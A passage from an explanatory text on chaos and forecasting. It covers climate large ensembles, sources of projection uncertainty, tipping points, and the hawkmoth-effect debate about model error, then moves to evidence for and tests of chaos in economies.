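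Much of this variation comes from the atmosphere alone. Deser and colleagues also ran the atmospheric part of the model for 10,000 years, repeating the same cycle of ocean temperatures every year, and cut the record into 178 pieces of 56 years. Outside the tropics, the trends in these pieces varied about as much as those in the 40 runs. The atmosphere's state at any moment has little effect on it after a few weeks, but by chance some half-centuries still have more cold winters near the start and more mild ones near the end. The ocean matters more in the tropics, where rainfall trends varied two to three times as much when the ocean could respond.

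### Averaging to find the forced response

The members of a large ensemble have different internal variability and the same forced response, so averaging them cancels most of the first and keeps the second. If single runs typically differ from the forced response by σ, the average of N independent runs has a typical error, called the standard error, of:

standard error = σ/√N

If σ is 1°C, a single run is typically off by 1°C, the average of ten runs by 0.32°C and the average of 40 by 0.16°C. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Researchers then subtract the average from each run to find that run's internal variability, as in the last column of the table.

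Detecting a weaker forced response takes more runs. Deser and colleagues estimated that detecting a change of size X with 95 per cent confidence takes about 8/(X/σ)² runs, where σ is the typical difference between runs. It takes half as many if the direction of change is known beforehand, as it is for temperature. If greenhouse gases change rainfall by half of σ, detecting the change takes 32 runs. For changes between 2005–2014 and 2051–2060, fewer than three runs were enough to detect the change in temperature in most places. Detecting the change in winter rainfall took three to six runs in many parts of the tropics and more than 15 in the northern mid-latitudes.

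As in a weather ensemble, the real outcome behaves like one member rather than like the average, so it can differ from the average without showing that the model is wrong. The slowdown in global warming after the mid-1990s, for example, lay within the range of the CESM runs, though near its lower end. A trend outside the range of every run is more worrying. No CESM run matched the observed cooling of the Southern Ocean surface, which could mean that the model has a fault or that 30 runs are too few.

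For the same reason, someone planning reservoirs or power stations needs the range of the runs more than their average. Mankin, Lehner and colleagues (2020), in *The value of initial condition large ensembles to robust adaptation decision-making*, acknowledge that large ensembles take a lot of computing and can be biased, but consider them valuable for plans that must work across many possible futures.

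### How much of the uncertainty is chaos

Climate projections also differ because models respond differently to the same greenhouse gases, and because nobody knows how much people will emit. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, estimated how much of the uncertainty comes from each cause, using 15 models and three emissions paths. They fitted a smooth curve to each run and treated it as the forced response. They then measured three things:

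- **Internal variability:** how far the runs departed from their curves.
- **Model uncertainty:** how far the curves of different models differed on the same emissions path.
- **Scenario uncertainty:** how far the average curves for the three emissions paths differed.

Internal variability stays about the same size however far ahead a projection goes, but the differences between models grow as the planet warms. Different emissions paths give nearly the same temperatures for about 25 years, because the climate responds slowly to a change in emissions. In the first decade, internal variability accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere. By the ninth, uncertainty about emissions was the largest over much of the globe, but not at high latitudes, where models disagree most.

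Relative to the warming expected since 2000, the uncertainty in global temperature was therefore smallest about 40 years ahead, whereas the uncertainty in a weather forecast grows with lead time. By this measure, a projection for 2040 was more certain than one for 2010. For the British Isles, where internal variability is larger, the minimum came after about 65 years.

Lehner, Deser and colleagues repeated the calculation in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020), using the two generations of models from the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 reports. The table gives each cause's share of the uncertainty in global ten-year average temperature, with the older generation first in each cell. The share for internal variability is what remains after subtracting the other two.

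| Decade | Internal variability | Model | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 55% / 58% | 14% / 40% | 31% / 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% / 9% | 26% / 65% | 65% / 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 2% / 1% | 24% / 45% | 74% / 54% |

The two generations of models give similar estimates of internal variability. The newer models differ more from each other, largely because some warm much more strongly in response to greenhouse gases. Giving more weight to models that match recent warming brings the two generations closer together. Scenario uncertainty starts earlier in the older generation because its emissions paths begin to diverge in 2006, while those of the newer generation begin to diverge in 2015.

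Global averages hide large regional differences. For winter rain near Seattle, Lehner and colleagues attribute more than 70 per cent of the uncertainty to internal variability even at the end of the century. In an example from northern South America in the IPCC's 2021 report, two runs of the same model on the same emissions path differ by 1 degree in average temperature for 2081–2100.

The method of Hawkins and Sutton can underestimate the effect of chaos in a single region. It treats a smooth curve fitted to one run as the forced response, but the curve also follows slow internal swings. To measure the error, Lehner and colleagues applied the method to the members of one large ensemble as if they were different models. The true model uncertainty was therefore zero, but the method still produced some. At its largest, this false uncertainty was about 10 per cent of the total uncertainty for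 global temperature and between 10 and 50 per cent for the British Isles.

Some of the apparent disagreement between models therefore comes from chaos. Kay and colleagues compared 34-year winter temperature trends in their ensemble with those in single runs of 38 models. In many regions, the spread of trends in the two sets was statistically indistinguishable. Better models would not remove the part of the spread that comes from chaos. Starting simulations from the observed state of the ocean can reduce it, but only for forecasts up to about a decade ahead.

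The size of internal variability is uncertain. Lehner and colleagues found that its share of the uncertainty in global temperature early in the century varied by almost 50 percentage points, depending on which of seven models they used to estimate it. Observations cannot easily show which model is right, because the instrumental record contains only a few independent half-centuries.

### How past projections turned out

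Scientists can use old projections to test whether they can project the climate without knowing the weather. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures observed afterwards. None of the projections started from the observed state of the atmosphere and ocean. According to Skeptical Science, ten matched the observed warming, four showed too much and three too little.

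A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because its authors assumed the wrong emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather's team also compared the warming per unit of forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by outside influences. Suppose a model projected 0.6 degrees of warming from a 1.2 watt per square metre rise in forcing, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and the world warmed by 0.5 degrees. The projection was too warm, but the model's response was right, because both ratios are 0.5 degrees per watt. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

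The correction is fair, because chaos does not determine how much coal people burn. Some of the agreement may still be luck. RealClimate (2019), a climate scientists' blog where the study's own researchers discussed their results, describes the accuracy of the best early projection, by J. S. Sawyer in 1972, as "somewhat fortuitous". The study also tested only the global average, which chaos affects least. The study is good evidence against the claim that chaos makes all climate projection impossible, but it does not show that projections for a single region are reliable.

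### When the starting state could matter

The reply to Monckton's objection depends on the climate having only one set of long-run statistics. In the late 1960s, Lorenz questioned whether it does. He called a system transitive if almost every starting state leads to the same long-run statistics, and intransitive if different starting states can lead to permanently different statistics. Science of Doom's *Natural Variability and Chaos* (2014) points out that the usual argument about climate statistics holds only for a transitive system.

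In the 1963 system, the long-run climate depends on the starting state at some values of the heating r but not at others. At r = 28, almost every trajectory visits both lobes equally often in the long run. At r = 24.5, the two steady motions are stable, but there is also a chaotic attractor. A fluid that starts close to steady turning stays steady, while one that starts elsewhere can remain chaotic indefinitely, so a forecaster who knew only r could not predict which climate the fluid would have.

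Lorenz placed the almost-intransitive system between these types. It has one set of statistics in the very long run but stays in one pattern for long periods before switching to another. If it switches about once in a thousand years, the statistics of the next century depend on its current pattern. A scientist watching it could also mistake an internal switch for the effect of an outside influence.

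In 1990 Lorenz argued that the real climate is unlikely to be fully intransitive, because the changing seasons break up patterns that might otherwise last for ever. His small model of the atmosphere had two possible kinds of summer, and the chaotic winter determined which came next. His argument does not rule out almost-intransitive behaviour in parts of the system that the seasons barely affect, such as the deep ocean.

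While greenhouse gas concentrations keep changing, the climate never has time to settle onto a new attractor. In 2013 Joseph Daron and David Stainforth studied this problem in *On predicting climate under climate change*, using a very simple model of the atmosphere and ocean. When outside conditions changed, small ensembles gave a misleading picture of the model's climate, and Daron and Stainforth concluded that an ensemble may need several hundred members. Their model has only a few variables, so this number may not apply to a full climate model. But climate ensembles, like weather ensembles, can be large enough to estimate the average and still miss rare outcomes.

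### The ocean's memory

Climate scientists distinguish micro initial conditions, such as tiny changes in air temperature, from macro ones, such as a different state of the ocean. Micro differences soon produce unrelated weather, so researchers can sample their effects with a large ensemble of model runs. A macro difference can persist and shift the results of many runs in the same direction.

Kay and colleagues estimate that the deepest ocean has a memory of up to several thousand years. All their runs start from essentially the same ocean, so the spread among them doesn't include uncertainty about the ocean's initial state. Of the seven large ensembles that Lehner and colleagues used, three varied only the micro initial conditions, three varied only the macro initial conditions, and one varied both.

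The choice of starting conditions probably matters little for surface temperature after the first decade. Deser and colleagues cite a study of their 40 runs in which information about the starting state of the top 300 metres of ocean was lost within six to seven years, and sooner for surface temperature. They therefore calculated trends from 2005, six years after the runs began. The result comes from one model and does not cover the deep ocean, whose starting state affects sea level and the Atlantic circulation for much longer.

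### Tipping the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the north, the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The circulation helps sustain itself, because the salt it brings makes the northern water dense enough to sink. If rain and melting ice dilute that water, less of it sinks, less salt arrives, and the circulation weakens further. Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that a simple model with this feedback can have two stable states under the same outside conditions.

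The IPCC compares a system with two stable states to a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Random pushes can carry the ball over the hill between them while the landscape stays the same. An outside influence can also make the first valley shallower until it disappears and the ball rolls into the second. The IPCC gives the Atlantic circulation under climate change as an example of this second case. As the valley becomes shallower, a smaller push can move the ball out, so chaotic weather can affect whether and when it leaves.

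Climate models can behave this way. In 2023 Anastasia Romanou and colleagues reported ten runs of a NASA model that followed the same medium emissions path and differed only in their starting states. The Atlantic circulation weakened in all ten, but it later recovered in some and stayed collapsed for centuries in others, so small starting differences had a lasting effect on the model's climate around the North Atlantic.

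Nobody knows how close the real circulation is to such a threshold. Tipping points in climate models occur within narrow ranges of conditions, so a small model error can move or remove them. In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. It also found no sign of a planet-wide tipping point in projections for the next century, in which global temperature rises almost in proportion to total emissions. The possibility of a collapse therefore adds little uncertainty to projections of global warming, but much more to those for north-western Europe.

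It also limits the use of averaging. Suppose the circulation carries 17 million cubic metres of water a second in eight of ten runs and 5 million in the other two. The average is 14.6 million, which occurs in none of the runs. The researcher then has to report the two groups separately, with the number of runs in each.

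## Checking whether the model, not the starting point, is the larger problem

An ensemble of starting states shows how much a forecast depends on the start, but it does not show an error that all its members share. If a fault in the model makes every member 3 degrees too warm, the spread among them does not change. From a spread of 1 degree, a forecaster would expect the average to miss by about 1 degree, but it will typically miss by √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 degrees. Adding members makes the average more precise but leaves it 3 degrees too warm.

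### Two equations for one pond

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that model error is a worse obstacle to forecasting than chaos. They imagine a pond of fast-breeding fish, where r is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster with unlimited computing power uses the logistic map to predict r one week ahead:

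r → 4r(1 − r)

The fish really follow a slightly different rule:

r → (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + ε × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

When ε is 0.1, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. In the table, both start at exactly 0.3, so there is no initial error.

| Week | Forecaster's rule | True rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
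| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 | 0.102 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 | 0.304 |

Frigg and colleagues gave the forecaster an ensemble of 1,024 starting values and divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins. The forecast probability for each bin was the share of the ensemble that landed in it. They then ran the same 1,024 values through the true rule. The two sets of probabilities were similar after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight. When they repeated the test from 2,048 random starting points, the eight-week probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases.

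Frigg and colleagues use the term "hawkmoth effect" to mean that a small error in the equations of a nonlinear model can make its forecasts useless. Erica Thompson introduced the name in 2013 as a counterpart to the butterfly effect. Forecasters can allow for errors in the starting conditions by giving probabilities, but Frigg and colleagues see no comparable remedy for errors in the model.

In a simulation meant to show that four-week forecasts are also unsafe, the forecaster opens a casino. Gamblers bet on which bin the population will be in four weeks later, and the casino pays the reciprocal of the forecast probability, so a bin with a 1 in 16 chance pays £16 for every £1 bet. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each and bet a tenth of their money every round. One bets on bins with a forecast probability above a half, the next on those between a quarter and a half, and so on. None of them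 knows more than the casino. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least ten times their original money and two were broke. In 2,048 repeats, most casinos with £1 million in capital failed within a few rounds, and the last one failed after 40.

The casino loses money on outcomes whose probability the model underestimates. If the forecast gives a bin a 1 in 200 chance when the true chance is 1 in 20, each £1 bet on it at the forecast's odds returns £10 on average. Gamblers who bet on bins whose probability the model overestimates can lose only their stakes.

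The result also depends on how narrow the ensemble is. If the members start within 0.0001 of 0.3, the forecaster's rule puts them between 0.42 and 0.475 in week 8, and the true value of 0.345 lies outside that range. If they start within 0.001 of 0.3, they cover 0.19 to 0.72, which is vague but includes the true value. The risk of a misleading forecast is therefore greatest when forecasters measure the start very accurately and trust the model too much.

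### Objections from mathematics

The fish example is a single case, so Frigg and colleagues use structural stability to argue that the problem is general. A system is structurally stable if sufficiently small changes to its equations leave the overall pattern of its trajectories intact. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that some systems cannot be approximated by structurally stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should have to show that the model is stable. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously proved the link between instability and bad probabilities.

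Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, objects that they never define the hawkmoth effect mathematically, and that structural instability is not clearly analogous to chaos. Definitions of chaos concern what happens to nearby states in the distant future, while most definitions of structural stability compare two rules over a single step. He instead calls a set of models structurally chaotic if models arbitrarily similar to a given one can take the same starting state to any part of the state space. He proves that this happens if the true model is chaotic and scientists keep every model their data cannot rule out.

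This theorem supports Frigg and colleagues, but it counts some strange models as possible. One might treat a fish population of exactly 0.30001 differently from every other population. Such a rule changes the state only slightly, at one point, and ordinary chaos then enlarges the difference.

In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) argue that there is no general measure of how close two sets of equations are, so "arbitrarily close" has no fixed meaning for models. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019) add that structural instability shows only that a small change in a model can cause large errors, not that it will. They also argue that structural instability has no equivalent of the exponential growth rate that defines chaos.

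They also deny that the two fish equations are really close, and the way errors grow supports them. If errors double every week and the rule adds a new error of up to 0.005 each time, the total by week 8 could reach 0.005 × (2⁸ − 1), or about 1.3, which is more than the whole range. As with better measurement, making ε a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast by only about ten weeks.

The theorems also do not explain the fish example, because the two equations are equivalent in the sense that structural stability requires. Both curves rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0, and every trajectory of the true rule has a counterpart under the forecaster's rule. For example, the true trajectory that starts at 0.3 has a counterpart that starts at about 0.2996 and stays within about 0.002 of it for all eight weeks. The casino therefore fails without any structural instability, and we cannot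 use Smale's theorem to estimate how often such failures occur.

Lam (2021) takes a middle position in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, arguing that Smale's theorem allows for whole classes of stable climate models but that a change in the pattern of trajectories can still matter a great deal. In the 1963 Lorenz system, for example, a model that set the heating r just below 24.74 when the true value was above it could predict steady turning for a fluid that is really chaotic.

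### Whether the argument applies to climate

Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, treat the case against climate models as an argument by analogy and look for differences that weaken it. An important difference is that the fish forecast is for a particular week, while a climate projection is for averages over decades. In the fish example, the two sets of probabilities looked alike again by weeks 16 and 32, as both approached the long-run distribution.

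Frigg and colleagues reply that other models need not behave this way, and that a changing climate has no fixed long-run distribution to approach. They mainly criticise UKCP09, a set of British projections that gave probabilities for details such as the temperature of the hottest day in London in 2080, rather than climate projection in general. They say their argument casts no doubt on human-caused warming, which is supported by evidence from basic physics and observations.

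In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) argue that the criticisms fail and that model error limits any forecast from a structurally unstable model. But both camps accept, as Lam observes, that model error can ruin some forecasts, and they disagree mainly about how many.

Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, considers the comparison with chaos a distraction. Newton's equations are slightly wrong for Mercury, but over a century they misplace the planet in the sky by only about a fortieth of the Moon's width. The solar system is also chaotic, but small errors take about five million years to grow 2.7-fold. Dethier proposes checking whether a conclusion still holds under the other assumptions that the evidence allows. Seventeenth-century astronomers, for example, could hardly tell whether the Sun lay at the focus or the centre of a planet's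 nearly circular orbit. If it lies at the focus, gravity weakens with the square of distance, and if it lies at the centre, gravity strengthens in proportion to distance. The orbit's shape alone was therefore poor evidence for the law of gravity, however well it fitted the data.

The best version of Frigg and colleagues' argument does not need the theorems either. Thompson and Smith's 2019 paper *Escape from Model-Land* uses "model-land" for the imaginary world in which the model is perfect. They write, in a passage quoted in a blog post by Curry (2019), that ensemble probabilities apply only in model-land until someone asserts that the model is adequate for the purpose, not just the best available. Until the outcome is known, they say, an expert has to make the final judgement, because a model is "always blind to things it does not contain". In *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, they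 suggest that the main uncertainties in long-term climate projections may be the modellers' own implicit assumptions.

Weather forecasters can easily test their models against reality because they can compare hundreds of forecasts a year with the weather that followed, but nobody can do this for a projection of London's climate in 2080.

### Telling the two errors apart

Once a forecast has failed, a wrong start and a wrong model can look the same. Someone who saw only the true fish numbers could keep the wrong rule and blame the start, since moving it from 0.3 to 0.2996 makes the rule fit. But if the forecaster had measured the start to within 0.0001, no start within that range would fit, so the model would have to be wrong. If no plausible start reproduces the observations, the model is at fault, but finding one that does doesn't prove the model right. Vonich and Hakim had the same difficulty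 telling the two errors apart with GraphCast, where adjusting the start and adjusting the model reduced the error equally well.

Forecasters can learn more about model error from the first hours and days of a forecast, before chaos has enlarged the errors much. In 2001 David Orrell, Leonard Smith, Jan Barkmeijer and Tim Palmer published a way to measure model drift. They reset the model to the estimated state of the real atmosphere at short intervals, recorded how far and in which direction it moved away each time, and added up these departures. In ECMWF's model, model error grew roughly with the square root of lead time and was a major source of forecast error for the first three days.

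Unrelated departures produce square-root growth. Twelve of them, one every six hours for three days, add up to about 3.5 times the size of one, rather than the twelve times they would reach if all were in the same direction. Initial error grows exponentially, slowly at first and then faster, so an error curve that rises steeply at once and then flattens suggests model error. The evidence is imperfect because the estimated path also contains errors, and ECMWF's model has changed greatly since 2001.

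Faults that recur are easier to find because forecasters can average the errors of many forecasts with the same lead time, measured against a reanalysis such as ERA5. If single forecasts have random errors of 2 degrees, the average of 400 independent ones has a random error of 0.1 degrees, so an average error of half a degree is almost certainly systematic. But a reanalysis also comes partly from a model, and it can share the fault being tested where observations are sparse. Forecasters then need direct measurements, such as the balloon data that revealed ERA5's weak Hadley circulation.

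Another test is to change one component at a time. About a week before Hurricane Sandy struck the US East Coast in October 2012, ECMWF's model predicted that the storm would turn towards land, while many forecasts from the main American model still showed it heading out to sea. Nicholas Bassill reported in 2014 that the difference came mainly from the models' formulas for thunderclouds, not their starting states. Nabergall and colleagues, who also use Sandy as an example, grant that model error often dominates in weather forecasting.

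### Faults that many models share

Combining several models exposes some of the faults of each, because the models disagree. It cannot expose a fault that they have in common, and climate models often share computer code, formulas and simplifications. Suppose each model's error has a shared part of typical size c and an independent part of typical size s. The typical error of the average of N models is then:

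typical error = √(c² + s²/N)

If the error shared by all the models, c, is typically 0.5 degrees and each model's own error, s, is typically 1 degree, the average of 10 models is typically wrong by 0.59 degrees and the average of 40 by 0.52. Adding more models can't bring this below 0.5. But the models differ from each other only through s, so someone who assumed that 40 models were independent would expect an error of 0.16 degrees.

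Real models share faults. In 2022 Robert Jnglin Wills and colleagues compared large ensembles from 16 climate models with the ocean temperatures observed between 1979 and 2020. The eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled slightly over that period, while the models generally simulated warming there. The team estimated a chance of under 5 per cent that internal variability, as the models simulate it, could explain the large-scale differences. They could not rule out that the models underestimate slow natural swings, which would be a different shared fault.

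Frigg and colleagues argue that giving each model a weight would not solve the problem, because nobody can define the set of all possible models, let alone assign probabilities to its members, and the models people have built may not include a correct one.

Tests on past cases can detect faults that models share, if the modellers did not adjust their models to fit those cases. Old projections of global warming meet this condition, but there are few of them.

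### What to do with the result

The right response depends on what these tests find.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Different models fail in the same way from one starting state and do better from another | Improve observations or data assimilation |
| Errors recur in the same direction, or a second model does better from the same start | Correct the forecasts, and improve the model |
| Outcomes fall outside the ensemble too often, in varying directions | Widen the stated range |
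| No comparable past cases exist, and plausible models give different kinds of outcome | Decline to give probabilities |

Thompson (2013) warns that better physics in a complex model does not necessarily make its output more accurate. For example, a formula that makes too much cloud may offset another that lets in too much sunlight, so correcting only one makes the forecast worse. Forecasters should therefore test whether each change improves forecasts of the quantity they want to predict.

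For a perfect 51-member ensemble, the outcome should fall outside the members' range in 2 cases out of 52, or about 4 per cent. If it falls outside in 15 per cent of cases, the range is too narrow, and forecasters can use past errors to estimate how much to widen it.

Without such a record, widening the range is a matter of judgement. Frigg and colleagues tried having the casino treat no outcome as less likely than a chosen minimum. Two gamblers still made money with a minimum of 5 per cent, one with 10 per cent and none with 20 per cent. The resulting numbers are no longer probabilities, because they can add up to more than 100 per cent. If an event has a forecast chance of 95 per cent, a 20 per cent minimum raises the figure for its opposite from 5 to 20, making the total 115. The casino survives by offering worse odds, much as an insurer that doubts its model charges higher premiums.

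The IPCC made a similar adjustment in its 2013 report. It took the range that contained the middle 90 per cent of model results for future global temperature and called it only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, this rating allows for uncertainty up to 1.7 times the spread of the models.

Sometimes even a wider range would overstate what forecasters know. For example, nobody can locate the threshold for a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation. A forecaster who declines to give a percentage can still describe what a collapse would do to north-western Europe, so that planners there can check whether their plans would cope.

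## Finding out whether an economy is chaotic

Weather forecasters have good equations for the atmosphere, and models built on them show small errors growing exponentially. Economists have no comparable equations, so they have to work out from records of output, unemployment and share prices whether the economy produces its irregular movements by itself or outside events cause them.

### Shocks or internal cycles

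Most economists attribute business cycles to outside events. In 1933 Ragnar Frisch compared the economy to a rocking horse, which swings in its own rhythm when someone hits it but comes to rest unless the blows continue. A few years earlier Eugen Slutsky had added up runs of random numbers from a Russian state lottery and obtained waves that looked much like recorded business cycles. In the Frisch–Slutsky view, the economy would likewise settle down without shocks, which are outside disturbances that the model does not explain, such as wars, bad harvests and jumps in the oil price.

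*Complex Behavior in System Dynamics Models* (Day, 1981) suggested that nonlinear feedback inside the economy, rather than shocks, might explain irregular cycles. *Chaos in Foreign Exchange Markets* (Brooks, 1998) points out that a chaotic economy would be predictable in the short term, at least in theory, because fixed rules would govern it. In an economy driven by shocks, measuring the present more accurately does not reveal the next shock.

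### A growth model that becomes chaotic

In 1982 Richard Day published a growth model in which fixed rules alone produce chaos. People save a constant share of output, and their savings become the next period's capital. More capital raises output at first, but it also causes pollution, which eventually stops production altogether. In the simplest case, with a constant workforce:

output = B × k(1 − k)

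next k = s × output

Here k is capital per worker, as a share of the level at which production stops, s is the saving rate and B is a measure of productivity. If s is 25 per cent and B is 16, next k = 4k(1 − k), which is the logistic map. If k starts at 0.30, it goes to 0.84, 0.54 and then 0.99. Pollution then stops almost all production, people have almost nothing to save, and k falls to 0.02. Two periods later it is back at 0.32.

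A lower saving rate removes the chaos. At 18 per cent, k settles at 0.65, and at 20 per cent it alternates between 0.51 and 0.80. Chaos becomes possible above about 22 per cent.

These numbers are realistic only if each period lasts a generation. In the chaotic case k averages 0.5, so output per period averages eight times the capital stock. In rich countries a year's output is about a third of the capital stock, so producing eight times the stock takes about 25 years. The model might therefore describe very long waves, but it can't describe recessions. Errors would double about every 25 years, so an economist who knew k to within 0.01 could forecast it to within 0.1 for about 80 years.

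The length of the period also matters in *Chaotic Dynamics and Bifurcation in a Macro Model*, which Michael Stutzer published in 1980. He started from a model in which the labour force N grows more slowly as output per person falls:

growth rate of N = a − βN/Y, with Y = AN^α

If N changes continuously, it approaches a steady level smoothly, because a single variable moving along a line cannot keep reversing direction. If N changes in steps, it can overshoot the steady level, which becomes unstable when a is greater than 2/(1 − α). With α at 0.5, a would have to exceed 4, so the labour force would need to be capable of growing fivefold in one period. Even if a period lasts 25 years, that is more than 6 per cent a year, faster than human populations grow naturally.

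### Chaos among people who plan ahead

In 1985 Jean-Michel Grandmont showed that an economy can be chaotic even when people plan sensibly, rather than saving by habit as they do in Day's model. In Grandmont's model, people work when young, spend their savings when old and forecast prices correctly. If they expect their savings to buy more, work pays better, but they can also work less and still buy as much when old. When this second effect is strong enough, output can cycle or become chaotic.

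Markets in Grandmont's model work perfectly, so a government that smoothed the cycles could make people worse off. Bullard and Butler (1991), in *Nonlinearity and Chaos in Economic Models*, likewise found that models with internal cycles generally offer no new justification for government intervention. Other economists doubted that Grandmont's model becomes chaotic at realistic parameter values.

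In 1986 Michele Boldrin and Luigi Montrucchio proved that almost any smooth rule for next period's capital, including a chaotic one, can be the best plan for someone with ordinary preferences and technology, though that person may have to be very impatient. Ten years later Tapan Mitra, Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano showed that a best plan can repeat every three periods, a standard sign of chaos in such models, only if people value a benefit one period away at less than about 38 per cent of the same benefit now. That would be extraordinary impatience if a period were one year, but over 25 years it works out at a discount of about 4 per cent a year, which is quite normal. This model too is therefore more plausible for generations than for business cycles.

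### Farmers who switch forecasts

Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, found chaos in a market where producers choose between a free forecast and an expensive one. Suppose farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price. They can assume the last price will continue, or pay £1 for an accurate forecast. They grow two more units for each £1 rise in the price they expect, and buyers want one unit less for each £1 rise in the actual price.

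If the price starts 10p above its steady level, farmers who use the free forecast grow too much and the price falls to 20p below. The next two prices are 40p above and 80p below, so the forecasts are wrong by 30p, 60p and £1.20. If a farmer's loss in pounds is the square of the error in pounds, the losses are 9p, 36p and £1.44, and the accurate forecast is worth buying after the third harvest.

Most farmers then buy it, and the price returns almost to its steady level. At that point the accurate forecast is no longer worth £1, so they stop buying it and the small remaining gap starts to double again. The number of harvests before the next crash depends on how small that gap is. Brock and Hommes proved that this can produce chaos if farmers switch readily enough to whichever forecast has been more profitable. In *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Hommes describes a similar model of a stock market,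 in which some traders judge what a share is worth and others follow past prices.

### Central banks and competing players

New Keynesian models, which many central banks use, assume that firms change their prices only slowly. In *Shilnikov chaos, low interest rates, and New Keynesian macroeconomics* (2022), Barnett, Bella and colleagues found chaos in a small model of this kind, using mostly parameter values that other researchers had estimated for the United States after 1982. The model's central bank raises interest rates by about 2.2 percentage points for each point that inflation exceeds its target. Economists recommend such a strong response because it should keep the economy close to a single steady path.

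In the model, inflation and interest rates can spiral away from the target, return close to it and spiral away again, often spending long periods below it. With the US inflation target, the conditions for chaos hold when the normal interest rate is between 4.1 and 13.5 per cent, but not if firms can change prices freely. Barnett and colleagues suggest that such chaos may explain why interest rates drifted down for decades.

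That explanation is speculative. The model allows many starting values of inflation for the same level of government debt, and it doesn't explain why people would settle on one that leads to chaos. In Barnett, Bella and colleagues' *Chaos in the UK New Keynesian Macroeconomy*, chaos also appears for only some of the basic model's possible settings. It appears easily in the low-inflation period, but not at all in the high-inflation period, when the central bank responded weakly to inflation.

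Chaos can also come from competition between people who learn. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with many possible moves and random, fixed payoffs. The players learned from experience, favouring moves that would have earned high payoffs in earlier rounds. Their strategies became fixed in some games, cycled in others, and in others became chaotic, sometimes with so many variables involved that the behaviour was effectively random.

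Chaos is more common in games with more players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) calculated that the range of conditions in which everyone settles on a single outcome shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, chaos appeared only as the players' memory became unlimited, but with three or more players it appeared with limited memory too. The payoffs in these games were random and fixed, unlike those in real markets, so the result shows only that chaos arises easily when many people compete.

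### Self-sustaining cycles without chaos

An economy can produce its own cycles without being chaotic. Beaudry, Galizia and Portier (2020), in *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis*, argue that the US economy may have a limit cycle, a repeating pattern like the swing of a clock's pendulum. In a boom, banks consider lending safe and charge little for risk, so households borrow to buy houses and cars. This spending keeps unemployment low, which makes lending safe. Once households have enough of these goods, they spend less and the process reverses.

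Beaudry and colleagues' main evidence, in the 2018 version of their paper, is that hours worked in the United States between 1947 and 2015 varied most strongly over cycles of about 38 quarters. Economists usually define business cycles as lasting up to 32 quarters, so earlier studies could miss the pattern. Standard methods also assume that the economy's steady state is stable, which rules out a limit cycle. When Beaudry and colleagues dropped that assumption, their model could reproduce business cycles with only brief shocks, which make the cycle irregular but do not cause it.

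If the steady state is unstable, the economy will not settle there. Beaudry and colleagues noted in a 2016 conference paper that it is also very unlikely to keep moving further away, since unemployment would then approach 0 or 100 per cent. That leaves lasting fluctuations, but the record contains only about seven 38-quarter cycles, and cyclical shocks could produce the same pattern. Beaudry and colleagues also stress that they estimated only one model.

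A limit cycle is much easier to forecast than chaos, because an initial error shifts the predicted date of the next recession but does not grow exponentially.

### Testing a series for chaos

Benhabib, in *Chaotic Dynamics in Economics*, reports that standard models can produce chaos even with ordinary settings, but that nobody has produced definitive evidence of it in real economies. Economists who look for that evidence usually work through these steps:

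1. Convert the series to growth rates, to remove its trend.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts each value from earlier ones, and keep the prediction errors, called residuals.
3. Group each value with the ones before it, to rebuild the states of the system.
4. Estimate how many dimensions those states occupy.
5. Test whether the residuals are independent of one another.
6. Estimate the largest Lyapunov exponent.

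The first step matters because, in a series with a strong trend, values are close together mainly when they are close in time. The states then lie along a thin line, which makes the series look like the product of a system with few variables. Brooks cites a 1986 proof by William Brock that even linear random series with long memories can look this way.

In theory, the second step does not change the dimension or exponent of a chaotic system. In practice, it can hide chaos, according to work cited in LeBaron's *Chaos and Nonlinear Forecastability in Economics and Finance* (1994), so it makes sense to test the series both with and without this step.

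The third step uses the same method as estimating an exponent from measurements. If a state consists of m successive values, a record of n values contains n − m + 1 states. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that these states reproduce the geometry of the original attractor if m is at least 2d + 1, where d is the number of dimensions of the system.

### The correlation dimension and the sample-size bound

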